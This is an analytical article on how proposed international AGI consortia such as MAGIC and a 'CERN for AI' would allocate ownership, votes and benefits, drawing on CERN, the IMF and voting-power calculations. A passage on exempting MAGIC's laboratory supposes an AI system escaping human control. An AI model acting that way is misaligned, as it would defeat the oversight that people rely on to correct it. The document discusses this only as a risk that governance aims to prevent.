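# Ownership and Voting in Proposals for an International AGI Consortium

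## What ownership, votes and benefits mean in a consortium of states

An international AGI consortium is a proposed project in which several states would jointly fund and govern the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people, although the exact threshold varies between authors. Some designs admit companies as well as states. The proposals draw on earlier joint ventures, particularly CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, and Intelsat, which set up the first global network of communications satellites.

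One argument for a consortium is that its members would share the cost. States have long pooled money for scientific machines that none of them wanted to pay for alone, and the largest AI models need a great deal of computing power. This argument is limited, because a rich state or company might be able to pay by itself. The other arguments concern safety and power. If rivals compete to reach AGI first, each has a reason to cut its safety work short for fear that the others will. A single project removes that pressure only if nobody outside it is building AGI. The research organisation Forethought, in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), notes that proposals of this kind generally require all frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models, to happen inside the project and within limits.

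Forethought also argues in the same series that if AI speeds up AI research enough to cause an "intelligence explosion", the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. It concludes that a coalition of democratic governments, rather than one country, should build AGI under explicitly interim arrangements, and that countries outside the coalition should receive major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. How much weight this argument deserves depends on how large an intelligence explosion one expects. Even with a modest one, the partners would have to settle who owns the project, who decides what it does, and who receives what it produces.

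### Owning, deciding and receiving

In an ordinary company, a share usually carries both a vote and a part of the profit. The founders of a consortium could follow this model, so that a state owning 30 per cent would cast 30 per cent of the votes and receive 30 per cent of whatever the project yields. They could also set each state's ownership, votes and benefits separately.

An **equity share** is the fraction of the project that a member owns, and it entitles the member to the same fraction of any distributed profit. A **voting share** is the fraction of the votes that a member casts. Under **weighted voting**, members have different numbers of votes, which can be based on investment, usage, population or bargaining. At the World Bank's main lending arm, votes mostly follow each state's share of the capital. Members also hold capital in the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, a World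 Bank body that insures foreign investors against non-commercial risks, but additional "parity votes" give developing countries as a group the same voting power as developed ones. Both examples come from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough note that relied heavily on conversations with language models and is therefore more useful for comparisons than as a legal authority.

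A consortium could distribute benefits to states that have no ownership stake or vote. These benefits could include profit and access to its models, technology or scientific results. In its 2023 literature review of proposed AI institutions, the Legal Priorities Project treats joint research and the distribution of benefits as different institutional models. It classes "CERN for AI" and the Multilateral AGI Consortium as joint research, and gives Gavi, the vaccine alliance, as an example of distributing benefits. According to Forethought, Gavi's board has five seats for developing countries, which receive the vaccines, and five for donor countries, which pay for them.

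### How the same shares give different power

In a hypothetical consortium of three members, A holds 50 per cent of the equity, B holds 30 and C holds 20. They share any distributed profit in those proportions, whatever the voting rule.

Under a **simple majority**, a proposal needs more than half of the votes. A **supermajority** rule requires a larger share, such as two thirds. Under a **double majority**, a proposal must pass two counts, such as one of votes held and one of members. A **blocking minority** is the smallest share of votes that can stop a decision. It is half under a simple majority, more than a third under a two-thirds rule, and more than 15 per cent under an 85 per cent rule.

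The last column of the table below gives each member's Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power. If three members come out in favour of a proposal one after another, they can do so in six different orders. In each order, one member's support turns a losing group into a winning one. A member's index is the share of the six orders in which that member's support does this.

| Voting rule | Smallest groups that can pass a proposal | Members that can block alone | Decisive in how many of six orders (A / B / C) |
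|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, simple majority | Any two members | None | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Votes by equity, simple majority | A+B or A+C | A | 4 / 1 / 1 |
| Votes by equity, two thirds | A+B or A+C | A | 4 / 1 / 1 |
| Votes by equity, 75% | A+B | A and B | 3 / 3 / 0 |
| Votes by equity, 85% | All three together | Each of them | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Double majority: over half of votes by equity, and two of three members | A+B or A+C | A | 4 / 1 / 1 |

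Raising the voting threshold from one half to two thirds changes nothing in this consortium, because A can reach either threshold with either partner. At both thresholds, B has no more power than C despite holding ten percentage points more of the vote. At 75 per cent, B gains a veto and C's votes can no longer affect any decision, although C still receives a fifth of the profit. At 85 per cent, C is as powerful as A because all three must agree. The changes happen just above 70 and 80 per cent, which are A's combined totals with C and with B respectively.

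The double majority looks redundant here only because A holds exactly half the votes. If A bought one percentage point of equity from B, it could pass every simple-majority decision alone, and the remaining 49 per cent of the votes could not change the outcome. Requiring two of the three members to agree as well would force A to find a partner.

Real organisations use all of these devices. At the International Monetary Fund, amendments need 85 per cent of the votes, and only the United States has enough votes to block them by itself. In the Council of the European Union, most proposals need the support of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. Blocking a proposal on the population count takes at least four states, so the three largest cannot do it by themselves. ITER, the international fusion reactor project, weights votes by contribution, with 45.6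 per cent for Europe and 9.1 per cent for each of the other six members. However, according to Forethought, the budget, changes to cost sharing and the admission of new members all require unanimity, so on those questions Europe has no more power to block a decision than any other member.

### The cost of strict rules and of loose ones

In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, the legal scholars Posner and Sykes (2014) trace the trouble with international voting to a trade-off between decision costs, the effort of assembling enough votes, and exploitation costs, the losses that fall on outvoted members. Raising the required majority makes decisions slower and harder to reach, but reduces the number of states that can be outvoted. In the invented consortium, an 85 per cent rule would let C block a training run until it obtained some unrelated concession. Under a simple majority, A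 and B could award every contract to their own firms and leave C to pay its share.

The United Nations has a body near each end of the scale. The General Assembly decides most matters by majority, so it reaches decisions easily and powerful states often lose. Those states foresaw this and made sure that the Assembly's resolutions would not bind them. In the Security Council, whose resolutions are binding, the great powers insisted on vetoes and the small states on a high supermajority, and Forethought describes the result as gridlock by default. An AGI consortium could hardly rely on non-binding resolutions, since it would have to spend money, run computers and decide whether to release a model, and some of these decisions would need to bind the members that voted against them.

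Posner and Sykes regard the difficulty as intellectual rather than political, because nobody has found a familiar rule that permits efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests. They suggest quadratic voting, in which the price of votes rises with the square of the number a member casts, so that members spend most on the issues that matter most to them. They think it could solve the problem in theory but may be too unusual for states to adopt soon. They also predict that groups of similar states will accept lower voting thresholds than mixed groups, which seems right, since a member has less to fear from a majority with similar aims. By that logic, a consortium of close allies could use lower thresholds than one that included both the United States and China.

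Weighted voting changes who bears the risk, though it does not remove the trade-off. Powerful states join more readily when their votes reflect their size (the International Seabed Authority, which refused weighted voting, never gained the United States as a member). In return, smaller states face a greater risk of exploitation and have less reason to comply with decisions they could not influence. Compliance matters because no court or police force can make a sovereign state follow a vote. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* uses a formal model based on this fact to offer an explanation of why so many organisations keep unanimity despite its slowness: a state that has agreed to a decision has little reason to defy it.

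The most systematic evidence on which voting rules states choose is a data set of 266 intergovernmental organisations assembled for *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015). Of the organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, about 45 per cent used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted voting. The data set records one rule for each organisation, although many use different rules for different questions, and the percentages count a small regional body the same as the World Bank.

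Smaller organisations and those concerned with security tend to use unanimity, most United Nations agencies use majority voting, and development banks and commodity organisations typically use weighted voting. These precedents do not point to a single rule for an AGI consortium. It would probably have few members and touch on national security, which favours unanimity, but it would also depend on large and unequal payments, as development banks do, which favours weighted voting.

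### How CERN actually works

CERN is one of the models that writers on AGI governance cite most often, so its rules make a useful baseline. Twelve European states signed CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which entered into force the following year. According to CERN's *Our Member States*, the organisation now has 25 member states and 11 associate members. The United States and Japan are observers.

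CERN's members pay roughly according to their means. Every three years the Council, where all member states sit, sets a scale of contributions based on each state's average net national income, with room for adjustments in special circumstances. CERN puts total contributions for 2026 at 1.23 billion Swiss francs. Germany pays 20.4 per cent of this, the United Kingdom 15.1 per cent, France 13.0 per cent and Estonia 0.17 per cent.

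Each member state has one vote in the Council, however much it contributes, so Germany's vote counts the same as Estonia's. The Council decides by simple majority unless the Convention provides otherwise. The budget needs two thirds of the states represented and voting, and admitting a new member needs unanimity. On the 2026 figures, the thirteen smallest contributors together pay about 12.5 per cent of the total, but they could win a simple-majority vote with all 25 members present.

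The large contributors do have some protection at an earlier stage. The budget first goes to the Finance Committee, where each state again has one vote but certain decisions also require a financial majority. Under CERN's *Mandat du Comité des finances* (2022), a favourable recommendation on the budget needs three things:

- two thirds of the states represented and voting;
- states that pay 70 per cent of the contributions of those present, with abstentions counting against;
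- states that pay 51 per cent of all members' contributions.

If every member attended, Germany could block the recommendation together with the United Kingdom, France or Italy (with Italy only just, at 30.08 per cent). This could only delay a decision, because the Council's rules of procedure (CERN, 2023) allow the Council to vote if the committee has withheld its recommendation a second time, and only the number of states counts in that vote.

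Associate members of CERN pay a reduced contribution and receive reduced benefits. India's reduced contribution for 2026, 18.9 million francs, is still larger than those of 11 of the 25 full members. Associate members may attend the Council, except in closed session, but cannot vote. Observers may attend only open sessions and also cannot vote.

CERN has no shares and distributes no profit. Its nearest equivalent to equity is a claim on any surplus if the organisation dissolves, which the remaining member states would divide in proportion to what they have contributed. New members also make a special payment towards facilities that others have already funded. The Slovenian news agency STA, in *Slovenia to become full member of CERN in second half of 2025*, described Slovenia's payment of 4.4 million francs as one for "co-ownership of infrastructure". Under the Convention, however, such payments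 reduce the existing members' contributions and bring the new member no dividend. While CERN operates, members get access to its programmes, jobs and training for their nationals, and contracts for their industries. CERN must publish its scientific results or make them generally available, and it may not work on military requirements.

A "CERN for AI" often takes only its name from CERN. An AGI project would have something to sell, and its members might well consider the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, too dangerous to publish. A design that gives investors shares, ties votes to money or keeps its main results secret departs from the CERN Convention on those points. It also needs a rule for dividing income among its members, for which CERN offers no precedent.

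## The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), 2023

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an international institution with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Its member states would protect this monopoly with a moratorium on all other training runs above a certain size. The institution is also called the Multilateral AGI Consortium, for example in the article quoted in the forum post *We can prevent AI disaster*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares proposals like this one with the Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch Plans, two American plans from 1946 for international control of atomic energy.

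Hausenloy and colleagues argue for a monopoly because they think audits would come too late. Some proposals of the time relied on inspectors to test a model after a company had trained it, but a system might acquire dangerous abilities during training. Somebody would therefore have to watch each large run while it was under way and be able to abort it. In their view, that requires one centralised facility and a simultaneous ban on development anywhere else.

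The paper proposes that MAGIC be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. It is fairly specific about how the facility would operate but much vaguer about the collective property, which concerns what states would get for joining.

### A monopoly backed by a training limit

Members would enforce MAGIC's exclusive rights by controlling computing power. Each state would require cloud companies on its territory to refuse any training run above a fixed number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that make up a run. Cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs, so Hausenloy and colleagues expect that states would not need new domestic monitoring, although members would have to verify each other's compliance. In the longer term, members would also track advanced chips. They would withhold the chips, their designs and the manufacturing equipment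 from states that had not signed or had broken the rules.

The suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP appears only in a footnote. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), a follow-up from the same month, describes it as around the size of ChatGPT. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, already twenty times the limit. According to *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, a 2026 proposal that builds on MAGIC, training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year. Three years at that rate would take the largest runs from GPT-4's level to roughly 2 × 10^27 FLOP in late 2026, some two thousand times the limit. This is an extrapolation, since companies rarely publish their training compute, but even if it is ten times too high, the largest runs would still be at about two hundred times the limit.

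A fixed limit also becomes looser every year, because better training methods get more out of the same amount of computing. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore expected MAGIC to lower it over time. According to the 2026 proposal, training efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 achieves what would have taken about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4. To keep the limit as strict as it was in 2023, members would have to cut it to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. Miotti and Wasil would have MAGIC set and revise the limit. That would be among its most important decisions, since the limit determines what every company in the world may build, but neither paper specifies who would vote on it.

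Inside the facility, researchers would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly add capability. If they failed, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that safer designs may take longer to develop and do not yet have much empirical support. Some of the safety research could also be dangerous if misused. For instance, a technique for getting the same ability out of a smaller model might make the largest models considerably stronger. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

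Security would be far stricter than at CERN. MAGIC's computers would not be connected to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate compartments and undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They would sign non-disclosure agreements enforceable by imprisonment, and could not work on similar projects after leaving. The site would be somewhere neutral, such as Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues also allow for a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would diversify the research but be harder to secure.

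The MAGIC paper cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep a secret. The project is a poor precedent for a consortium that might include both the United States and China, because Soviet spies inside it passed on details of the bomb's design.

### What members would receive

MAGIC would begin with narrow systems for specific scientific problems, so its first benefits would be discoveries. Hausenloy and colleagues mention extensions of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and medical advances such as a cure for cancer. Once MAGIC had checked that a result posed no safety risk, it could give the result to every member, because sharing information with one more member costs little or nothing.

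General-purpose systems would come later, if MAGIC judged them safe enough. Hausenloy and colleagues expect these systems to automate a large fraction of the work people now do and generate enormous economic value. Members would also share this value "equitably".

Sharing money is harder than sharing discoveries, because a dollar paid to one state is not available to another. The paper proposes no equity shares or distribution formula, and it does not explain where the money would come from. An ordinary consortium could sell its product and divide the profit among its owners. Here, member states would deploy the systems, and most of the gains would presumably appear in their own economies as company profits, wages or tax receipts. Sharing those gains would require transfers from the states that gained most from AGI to those that gained less. Such transfers would be closer to an international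 tax than to a dividend, and governments would find them harder to agree on.

India and Singapore show how much room the word "equitably" leaves. India has about 1.45 billion people and an annual economic output of roughly $4 trillion, while Singapore has about 6 million people and an output of roughly $0.55 trillion. If they were the only two members and had $100 billion to divide, three simple rules would give these results:

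| Rule | India receives | Singapore receives | Per person in India | Per person in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amount per state | $50 billion | $50 billion | $34 | $8,300 |
| In proportion to economic output | $88 billion | $12 billion | $61 | $2,000 |
| Equal amount per person | $99.6 billion | $0.4 billion | $69 | $69 |

Singapore's payment is about 120 times larger under the first rule than under the last. A rule based on need might give Singapore nothing, since its output per person is more than thirty times India's. Each of these rules is arguably equitable. Singapore could argue that states join as equals and accept the same restrictions, and India could argue that the benefits are for people rather than governments. These benefits are a large part of what MAGIC offers in return for obeying the moratorium, so a government cannot judge the offer without knowing which rule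 applies.

The same problem arises with votes. Hausenloy and colleagues write that states which would otherwise be sidelined in a technology race could "meaningfully influence" the development of AI. Singapore would have as much influence as India if each state had one vote, but if votes were allocated by population, Singapore would have 0.4 per cent of the total and India could decide anything that did not require unanimity. The paper proposes no voting rule. Besides the training limit, members would need a way to decide whether a system was safe, when to release a result and whether to resume work after a halt.

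### Wide membership and secret research

MAGIC needs as many members as possible, because a company could train a forbidden model in any state outside the moratorium. It also needs to keep its research away from people who might misuse it, which is easier with fewer participants. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and propose broad membership in the moratorium but narrow access to the most advanced research.

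The selection process for researchers would weigh expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, as far as possible, international representation. According to the paper, states with no scientists in the laboratory would still have reasons to join, because they would share in the economic benefits and in a safer world.

This resolves the conflict but places a lot of trust in whoever runs the laboratory. A state with no scientists inside could not easily check whether MAGIC was following its own safety rules, or whether members with scientists inside were taking knowledge home. Even CERN's associate members can read its published results. A state with no access to MAGIC's research would depend almost entirely on its votes and its share of the benefits for protection, and the paper does not define either.

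Hausenloy and colleagues expressly set aside political feasibility and the laws a ban would require. They suggest only a plausible route, in which the United States and a small group of other countries adopt national moratoria that later become the basis for a treaty. They cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. That comparison is too favourable, because industry already had substitutes for those chemicals within reach, while a country that gave up frontier AI would have none until MAGIC produced one.

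Miotti and Wasil proposed a timetable in which most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within twelve months of the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but no such treaty was signed in that time.

### Later versions

Miotti and Wasil also propose making MAGIC a regulator. It would certify the national authorities that supervise models below the training limit, and maintain a "kill switch" that governments could use to quickly halt AI development or withdraw a model from use. States that joined would get technical expertise from MAGIC, while those that refused would face export controls on advanced chips and possibly sanctions. Miotti and Wasil describe the arrangement as "democratic oversight", but they don't specify any election or voting rules.

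The moratorium became a draft treaty in November 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have states prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. The prohibition covers possession and use as well as development, so if states adopted it now, it would outlaw commercial models already in service. The treaty would enter into force after two ratifications. It obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith over an agency that would enforce the ban, study how to control powerful AI and adjust the limits. Its one-sentence article on benefits promises cooperation on distributing them "globally", whereas the MAGIC paper reserves them for signatories. The draft does not establish a consortium, and it contains no equity shares or voting rules.

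ControlAI, a nonprofit that Miotti founded, returned to the idea in 2024 with *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for at least 20 years. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute Podcast, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti explained that the plan divides MAGIC's work between two bodies. An International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor compliance. A laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, would do research too risky for private companies. Signatories would receive its results once GUARD had proved them safe, in some cases through channels open only to their governments.

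Miotti presented GUARD as a way to make the promise of shared benefits credible and to keep any one power from taking sole control of the technology. Society, he said, would still have to work out how to distribute the wealth. The summary that ControlAI published with the plan doesn't specify equity shares or voting weights either. One reader of that summary suggested that GUARD sell stock and paid access to its models, as companies do, so that the industry would be more willing to accept it. Selling stock would settle who owned the laboratory, but it would also give GUARD shareholders with an interest in revenue, which could conflict with a duty to stop work whenever safety is in doubt.

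*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, by a different author, comes closest to supplying what the original paper lacks. An international organisation would control most of the world's frontier computing power, and states would appoint its leaders for fixed terms. It would punish violations by restricting access to models or computing power, and heavier penalties would require the support of more members. A quota system could allocate computing power to better reflect population and need. In the example above, this would favour India, but the proposal has no formula for weighing population against need.

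The same proposal would let about 30 per cent of the members switch off computing facilities that they considered dangerous. This goes further than an ordinary blocking minority, which can only prevent a decision. If each of 20 member states had one vote, any six could shut a facility down, even if all six were very small. The rule makes sense if the greatest danger is a reckless project that most members are too timid or too invested to stop. But it would also let any six states threaten a shutdown to get their way in other disputes, including those over their quotas. The proposal gives 30 per cent as an illustration and accepts that the right figure might even be above 50.

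### The objection to exempting one facility

Every version of MAGIC that includes a laboratory exempts that laboratory from the moratorium. In *International treaty for global compute caps*, a discussion of Miotti's draft treaty, one commenter called such an exemption a very bad idea. The limit exists because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and this is as true of an international organisation as it is of OpenAI or the American military. If an AI system escaped human control, it would not matter who had built it or how much security surrounded it.

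The commenter argues that if the limit is so low that exceeding it is certainly safe, states will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If it is high enough that runs above it are dangerous, they are dangerous for MAGIC to carry out as well. The commenter also thinks that people could accept a ban with no exceptions, but not one that lets a supposedly more responsible group build the forbidden technology and keep control of it.

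Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss this objection, but judging from their paper, they would probably answer that the danger depends partly on how people build a system and how quickly. MAGIC would begin at an existing level of capability, increase it only after proving the previous step safe, and stop if it could not. It would be free to stop because, if the moratorium held, it would have no competitors.

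This is a good answer to the charge that MAGIC would simply repeat what the companies do. MAGIC would also leave one place where a catastrophic accident could begin, rather than several. But the answer depends on a proof of safety that nobody can yet produce, and Miotti and Wasil write that AI experts do not know how to show "affirmative safety". If MAGIC followed its rule strictly, it might never train a model above the limit. The exemption would then do no harm, but members would never receive the general-purpose systems and economic gains they were promised. If MAGIC relaxed the rule, the commenter's objection would apply in full. Members who had given up their own AI industries in return for those gains would have a strong reason to relax it, so who judges the evidence, and by what majority, matters a great deal.

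Other draft treaties handle exceptions differently. The *Summary* (2026) of a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, keeps the prohibition on training above 10^24 FLOP. It also prohibits post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP and requires monitoring from 10^22 FLOP. *Article IV* of a related draft treaty, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, permits exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Some of these may exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Each exception needs a two-thirds majority of the agency's Executive Council.

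## A CERN for AI joined by countries and companies

MAGIC would rely on a worldwide ban to keep rivals from building AGI first. A voluntary project could instead start small and grow until no rival was close. Miles Brundage proposed such a project, which he calls a "CERN for AI", in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* in December 2024, soon after leaving his AI policy job at OpenAI. Countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, and it would eventually become the leading developer of advanced AI.

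His moral argument is that superhuman AI would put everyone at risk, so everyone deserves to benefit from it, and the people who build it should answer to all of humanity rather than to shareholders or one country's citizens. His first practical argument is that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher can each help only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable models. His second is that a project far ahead of the rest could spend more time on safety, which is hard for companies in close competition.

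Other writers use "CERN for AI" for more modest institutions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions a centre that would supply computing power to large research projects, another for public goods such as clean energy and medical research, and a third for AI safety.

### Security first, then safety, then capability

Members would begin with chips and data centres, because thieves could steal anything the project built before it was secure. Brundage sets the target at level 5, the highest on the research organisation RAND's scale for the security of model weights, which means protection against the most capable states. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) wrote that no company yet met even level 3, which would probably stop criminal gangs and insiders.

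Under Brundage's plan, companies might share a site's power supply and guards but keep separate chips. The project would try dividing up its research secrets so that a defector could take only some of them. An agency such as the US National Security Agency might regularly try to break in. The project would be public, because a secret one would look like an attempt to race ahead. This step would succeed when nobody could remove a model's weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people.

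In the second step, companies would test each other's models for dangerous behaviour and use AI systems to speed up safety research. Outside scientists would study the inner workings of the most capable models without taking copies. The companies would also merge their safety policies into one plan for building more capable AI.

Members would combine their computing power, engineers and research secrets to build the AI only in the third step. Brundage expects progress to accelerate then, because no company has most of the relevant computing power and each knows things the others do not. Members would test the AI at agreed milestones. He expects it eventually to outperform any human organisation at any well-specified task on a computer. In the fourth step, members would distribute it around the world, mostly in weaker versions.

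He accepts that the steps would overlap, and nothing in the plan stops companies from improving their own models during the first two. The security-first rule would therefore apply only to the consortium itself, and its member companies could keep training their best models in data centres that were not yet secure.

The coalition would also grow in small steps. One company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, another might match it, and the first might then commit 3 per cent. Members could also sign commitments that took effect only once enough others had signed. If this worked, nobody would have to take a large commercial or military risk at any one time.

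### Where the AI is and who controls it

Brundage accepts that a badly designed consortium could make the concentration of power much worse. He proposes separating where AI capabilities are located, physically and institutionally, from how power over them is distributed. Putting the capabilities in one project would make them easier to secure and leave time for safety work, while spreading the power would protect everyone from whoever runs the project. He thinks members could do both, as CERN's members do when they jointly manage their scientific instruments. He also notes that governments often allow electricity companies to be monopolies but require them to provide wide access. He concedes that such arrangements sometimes fail.

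Neither precedent is very close. A state outvoted at CERN loses some money or an experiment it wanted, and an electricity company cannot use its power stations to overrule the government that regulates it. But anyone who could operate an AGI against the other members' wishes might no longer need their consent. The separation therefore depends on the security work of the first step. A vote has some force if many people must act together before anyone can copy or alter a model, but very little if a few engineers can do it alone.

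The host country also matters, because its police or army could enter a data centre regardless of the consortium's decisions. Brundage wants the United States to lead from the beginning, so many of the data centres would presumably be there. Spreading them over several countries would reduce any one host's control, but if each site kept a complete copy of the weights, any host could seize one. Brundage does not discuss how to divide the sites among countries.

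He gives examples of how decisions would be made rather than a full set of rules. Governments and the public would have a say in the rules for the AI's behaviour and in how much risk to accept. He asks, for instance, whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of capability. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the expected loss is about 8,000 lives, and ten such steps would bring the total risk to about one in 100,000. The public could reasonably set such a limit, but nobody knows how to measure so small a risk in a new kind of system, so the experts who judged whether a model met the limit would still hold a great deal of power.

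Higher-stakes decisions would need approval from a wider range of people and institutions. Brundage compares this to amending the American constitution, which three quarters of the states must ratify. Any 13 of the 50 states can therefore block an amendment, and the 13 smallest have less than 5 per cent of the population. Brundage gives no thresholds or voting weights for the consortium, so readers can't work out how small a group could block a decision.

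### The member that gains from delay

Brundage himself warns that a company or country with a secret AI project could use its vote to slow the consortium down while it caught up. For example, if its project were 12 months behind and the consortium had to vote every three months before moving to the next level of capability, the member could catch up by blocking four votes in a row while continuing its own work. It would catch up faster if it could use what it learned inside the consortium in its own project.

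Requiring more members to approve a decision makes this problem worse. The decision to build more capable AI has the highest stakes, so it would need the widest agreement, but it is also the decision that a member with a secret rival project most wants to delay. The other members could not easily tell whether a member voted no to protect a secret project or because it was worried about safety. Weighting votes by investment might not help, because the members with the largest shares can best afford a secret project. In the invented three-member consortium, a 75 per cent rule gives only the two largest members a veto.

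A company that has committed 3 per cent of its computing power to the coalition could openly run a rival project with the other 97 per cent. For much of the coalition's growth, its member AI companies would still be competing with it, and each would have some reason to vote for delay.

Brundage suggests giving some decisions to randomly selected people, who would have no stake in the outcome beyond humanity's continued well-being. He does not specify which decisions, how many people, or which population they would come from.

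Random selection could weaken a large country's power to block proposals, but only slightly if its citizens vote as their government wishes. Suppose that a country with 40 per cent of the members' combined population opposes a proposal that needs two thirds of the votes. If governments vote in proportion to population, the country can always block it. If a random panel of 100 people votes instead, blocking it takes 34 noes. If all the country's citizens on the panel vote no, they will block the proposal about nine times in ten. But if each has only an even chance of voting no, and everyone else votes in favour, the proposal will fail less than once in a thousand draws.

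Random selection would therefore help only if panel members felt free to ignore their governments. They would need a secret ballot and protection from pressure. They would also rely on experts to explain the evidence, and the consortium's own experts might be reluctant to recommend stopping work that their jobs depended on.

Members could also try to find the secret project. Brundage expects countries in the coalition to use surveillance and espionage against outsiders. The consortium's AI could look for suspicious patterns in chip sales, or for scientists who had stopped publishing. He proposes these methods for rivals outside the coalition, but members could also use them on each other. A rule suspending the vote of any member that refused inspection would address the problem more directly than random selection, although the most powerful members would probably resist it.

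### Who would get access and who would get paid

In the last step, Brundage proposes several ways to share the AI. The options differ in what users would keep if they fell out with the consortium.

| Form of access | What users would receive | Could the consortium withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct problem-solving | Results from the most capable AI, for example in medicine | No, once it had published them |
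| Remote access to the most capable AI | Limited use, for local, national or regional problems | Yes |
| Remote access to weaker versions | Freer use of smaller models, or of models that spend less computing power on each answer | Yes |
| Secured data centres | A weaker model running on protected hardware nearby | Only if the hardware's controls held |
| Open weights | A complete copy, probably of a weaker model | No |

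Many of the weaker versions would be "distilled", meaning smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Brundage leaves open whether the consortium could one day safely publish the weights of its most capable model too. Until then, a country without a vote could lose remote access in a dispute and have no say in the decision. Publishing the weights would end that dependence but would also make them available to criminals.

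Brundage doesn't settle who would earn money from the AI. He is deliberately vague about which technology the consortium would give away, which it would release for anyone to commercialise, and which the companies that created it would sell. He calls this a key question and leaves it to the reader. He also leaves open whether the project would be a government agency, an international organisation or a nonprofit, so there are no equity shares to examine.

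His example of gradual growth shows how difficult it would be to set the shares. If one company has a million chips and another has 100,000, and each commits 1 per cent, the first supplies 10,000 chips and the second 1,000. Both have given up the same proportion of their chips, which might justify equal shares, but the number of chips they supply would justify shares of 91 and 9 per cent. Neither method can be used to value a research secret, a safety team or a government's money.

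### Reasons to join

Brundage emphasises security as a reason for countries to join. As the consortium grew, an adversary's military AI would make up a smaller share of the world's total, and members could spend less on military AI of their own. He considers a serious commitment to sharing benefits essential, because developing countries might otherwise miss out on advanced AI altogether. Countries that joined early could also please their allies and help shape the rules.

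Brundage hopes that every country would eventually take part. Besides the United States, the early members would include the rest of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and countries important to chip production, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. China could not stay out for long. Belfield, whose comments Brundage acknowledges, had proposed a similar American-led partnership of allies and companies, which would begin with a pilot and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Belfield's plan gives states a stronger incentive, since they would need to comply with international safeguards to import the most advanced chips, but it leaves agreements with adversaries until last.

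Brundage argues that companies might join to avoid heavy regulation or nationalisation, to earn revenue, to gain prestige, or because they thought it right. His examples of companies that would earn revenue are the AI chipmaker Nvidia, energy providers and construction firms, all of which would sell to the project or its members. An AI developer would have to give up secrets and perhaps its lead, and its return would depend on commercial rules that Brundage leaves open. The financial case is therefore weakest for AI developers, the companies the consortium most needs. Their main reason to join would have to be fear of regulation or nationalisation, which would persuade them only if governments seemed willing to act.

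Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has expressed some sympathy for the idea. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked him whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He answered "I think so" and added that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI came close, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). The question assumed that the other companies had already agreed, which is the hardest part to arrange.

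Brundage suspects that even willing companies would need special permission from governments, because antitrust law has no exception for safety. Felstead (2025) similarly warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from working together even when doing so is demonstrably beneficial.

Brundage acknowledges the objection that the consortium could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He would leave tasks such as chipmaking to private firms if they did them better, and avoid voting rules that limited every decision to what the most reluctant member would accept. He would also like a plan for winding the project down if it failed. That plan would have to specify who kept the model weights, which is difficult while their ownership is undecided.

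He is least certain about military use. His definition of the project excludes it, and countries could negotiate separate arms control agreements for less advanced AI. But he considers allowing defensive military work and sharing the results widely, so that no region gains an offensive advantage. This might make the project more attractive to the American government, but it would make China harder to reassure and give members more reason to keep secrets from each other.

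### The missing plan and the uncertain lead

At the lecture that prompted the post, a student asked why the idea was controversial. Brundage answered that it might go against some parties' interests. He later decided this was wrong, and that the biggest obstacle was the lack of a detailed plan to address concerns about feasibility, particularly the incentives of companies and countries. He admits that his own sketch provides only part of such a plan.

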